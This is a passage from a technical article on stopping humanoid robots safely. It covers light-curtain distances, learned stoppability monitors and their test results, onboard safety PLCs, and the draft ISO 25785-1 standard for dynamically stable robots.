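Ding and colleagues planned 20 to 30 trials of people entering the cell and 20 to 30 of people pressing the emergency stop at different points in the task, but they haven't published how often the robot stayed upright. They left other questions to a follow-up study, including how far the robot travels before stopping at different speeds, how often false alarms stop it, and how much message loss the link can tolerate.

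### How far away must the light curtain be?

ISO 13855 gives the minimum distance between a light curtain and the hazard behind it:

S = K × T + C

As in separation monitoring, K is the speed at which a person approaches, T is the time until the hazard stops, and C is the allowance for reach. At a walking speed of 1.6 m/s and a stopping time of 1.1 seconds, K × T is 1.76 m. If the curtain detects objects 30 mm wide, C is 8 × (30 − 14) = 128 mm. The total is 1.89 m, which is more than the shorter side of the Siemens cell.

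The formula assumes that the hazard stays in place, but a humanoid may be walking towards the curtain when someone steps through it. At 0.5 m/s, the robot could cover another 0.55 m in 1.1 seconds, which raises the distance to 2.44 m. The 1.3 seconds from the slowest communication-loss trial would raise it to 2.86 m.

Ding and colleagues add a separate braking distance to the robot's approach, which is cautious because their 1.1 seconds already include the stop. They keep the approach small by limiting the robot's speed and where it may walk. The calculation still depends on the balance controller, so if a software update made the robot take longer to stop, the curtain would be too close.

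### Why the whole chain has no performance level

If the failure rate of any stage in a stop function is unknown, the total failure rate is unknown too. In the G1 humanoid, a wireless receiver and the balance controller replace the two contactors of a conventional emergency stop. The robot's computer isn't safety-rated, and nobody has established the balance controller's failure rate, diagnostic coverage or resistance to common-cause failures.

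Ding and colleagues therefore claim only that engineers can evaluate the curtain, button and safety PLC with established methods, and that such components can reach PL e. Even for that part, they would have to repeat the calculation with data for the devices in their cell.

Better hardware would solve only part of the problem. The balance controller performs a safety function, and if it is a neural network, it can make systematic errors on any computer, as the person-detecting camera can.

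### Predicting whether a stop will work

One proposed remedy is a monitor that predicts whether the robot can still stop safely and intervenes before it can't. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained a neural network to do this for a G1 that took objects from a conveyor cart and carried them to another place. (This is a different team from the one behind Pre-VLA.)

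They replayed moments from the task in a simulator and triggered a stop from each one. If the robot reached a stable stance without falling or hitting anything, they labelled the moment safe. They then collected more examples of the kinds of moments the network had misjudged. Many of the unsafe moments came while the robot was picking up or placing an object, because its upper body could hit something as it moved into the stopping posture.

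The monitor can be stricter or more lenient. These are three of the settings that the team tested in simulation:

| Setting | Unsafe moments recognised | Safe moments recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 99.4% | 62.1% |
| Balanced | 94.1% | 93.6% |
| Lenient | 81.5% | 98.9% |

At the strict setting, the monitor would classify more than a third of safe moments as unsafe, so the robot would often stop unnecessarily. In a test on five new runs of the real robot, the monitor correctly classified 94.1 per cent of unsafe moments and 70 per cent of safe ones.

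When the researchers increased floor friction in simulation, the share of unsafe moments the monitor recognised fell from 88.8 to 74.7 per cent. They explain that the robot's feet normally slip a little during a hard stop, and that on a surface with more grip it can trip instead. A shop that laid rubber matting might therefore have to test the monitor again.

Sun and colleagues wrongly argue that recognising more than 99 per cent of unsafe moments meets the requirements of SIL 2. IEC 61508 allows a SIL 2 function to fail up to once in 100 demands only if those demands come no more than about once a year. A monitor that works continuously must stay below one dangerous failure per million hours. A monitor that missed 0.6 per cent of unsafe moments would meet that limit only if such moments occurred no more than about once in 6,000 hours, but in this task more than a quarter of the sampled moments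 were unsafe. Three of the researchers also worked on the later Siemens study, which is more cautious about such monitors.

A monitor also needs a fallback for when the robot can no longer stop upright. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (Long, Abbeel and colleagues, 2026) combines a learned stop with a damping mode, in which the motors resist joint movement as the robot goes down. Two networks estimate whether the learned stop is likely to succeed, and the robot attempts it only if both have rated success likely for the last five control steps, or a tenth of a second. The networks run continuously, so this check adds no delay when the stop command arrives.

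In simulation, the learned stop kept the robot upright in 96.4 per cent of 179,650 attempts that started from recorded human movements. It succeeded more than 94 per cent of the time at speeds below 2 m/s but was much less reliable at around 2 to 3 m/s, which is a good reason to limit walking speed.

A separate simulation tested the networks' decisions to approve or reject a stop. Of 797 stops that would have ended in a fall, the networks approved 31, or 3.9 per cent. They also rejected about one in ten of the stops that would have worked (1,491), so the robot would have gone to the ground unnecessarily. The starting points in this simulation resembled the training data. On the recorded human movements, the two networks together approved 18.5 per cent of the stops that would have failed.

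Long and colleagues also tested the stop on a physical G1, 30 times for each of five movements. It failed in 3 to 10 per cent of attempts for the three easier movements, and in 50 and 93 per cent for the two hardest. But they did not record the robot's posture, so they inferred the falls from the output of the same networks they were testing.

### Safety computers and room to fall

A safety-rated computer on the robot removes the dependence on a wireless link. After problems with the external controller, Agility Robotics added an onboard safety PLC, a category 1 stop and a control pendant to Digit. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that the PLC supports safety functions at PL d. That rating doesn't automatically extend to the balance controller, which still has to keep the robot upright until the power goes off.

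Agility's next step is to have the robot itself detect people. NVIDIA supplies the computer and safety software for this in Agility's fifth-generation humanoid. A good detector can trigger the stop earlier and give the robot more time and space to stop, but it doesn't make the stop itself more reliable.

The simplest remedy is to assume that the robot will fall and keep people out of the way. Agility Robotics has put physical barriers around every humanoid it has deployed at customers' sites. For a robot 1.3 m tall, the integrator could add at least 1.3 m to the separation distance, plus the reach of its arms and anything it carries. The distance should be greater still if the robot might slide or throw its load. The layout should also keep the robot away from stairs and shelves it could pull down.

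A lower posture also reduces the danger, because the robot has less far to fall. In September 2026, Agility unveiled a humanoid designed to work close to people (Claims Journal, *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People*, 2026). Tangermann's *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (2026) describes it dropping to its knees when a person comes round a corner. If the robot can also hold that position with its motors off, it has a resting state much like an arm with its brakes on, although it still needs its balance controller to kneel.

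### A standard for robots that balance

ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of a robot moving from place to place, and ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks, excludes robots that balance actively. A new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill these gaps, according to the proposal published by MTA, a British manufacturing association.

ISO's new standard, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, covers legged and wheeled robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". Cutting the power may therefore not stop such a robot safely, but the public summary doesn't specify how it must stop or how reliable its balance controller must be. By June 2026, the standard had reached stage 30.20, at which committee members review and comment on a draft. A second part will cover integrating the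 robots into applications.

*How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by Novanta, a supplier in the working group, gives a three-year timetable for development starting in July 2025, so publication is unlikely before mid-2028. DIN lists a parallel European project that began in January 2026. According to The Robot Report, an IEEE study group has called for measurable definitions of stability and standard tests of how robots respond to a fall. Without such tests, an assessor can't easily compare one manufacturer's "stable standstill" with another's.

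### Which learned parts can be overridden?

A separate safety controller can override a learned controller only if the robot has a safe state that doesn't depend on the learned controller. The loading arm has one because its brakes hold it still without the language model.

A humanoid may have one learned controller that chooses its tasks, such as a language model, and another that keeps it balanced. The safety controller can block the language model's requests while the robot stands still. It can't cut off the balance controller in the same way, because nothing else is holding the robot up. Pressing the emergency stop then sends a request to the balance controller, which may be the software that has failed.

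Engineers could add a simpler balance controller as a backup, as in the Simplex architecture, but they would have to show that it can take over in mid-stride and bring the robot to rest. They would also need sensors and motors that still work after the fault. For loading a milling machine, a fixed arm avoids the problem. If the shop needs a robot that moves between machines, an arm on a wide wheeled base that stays upright without power is much easier to stop safely than a humanoid.
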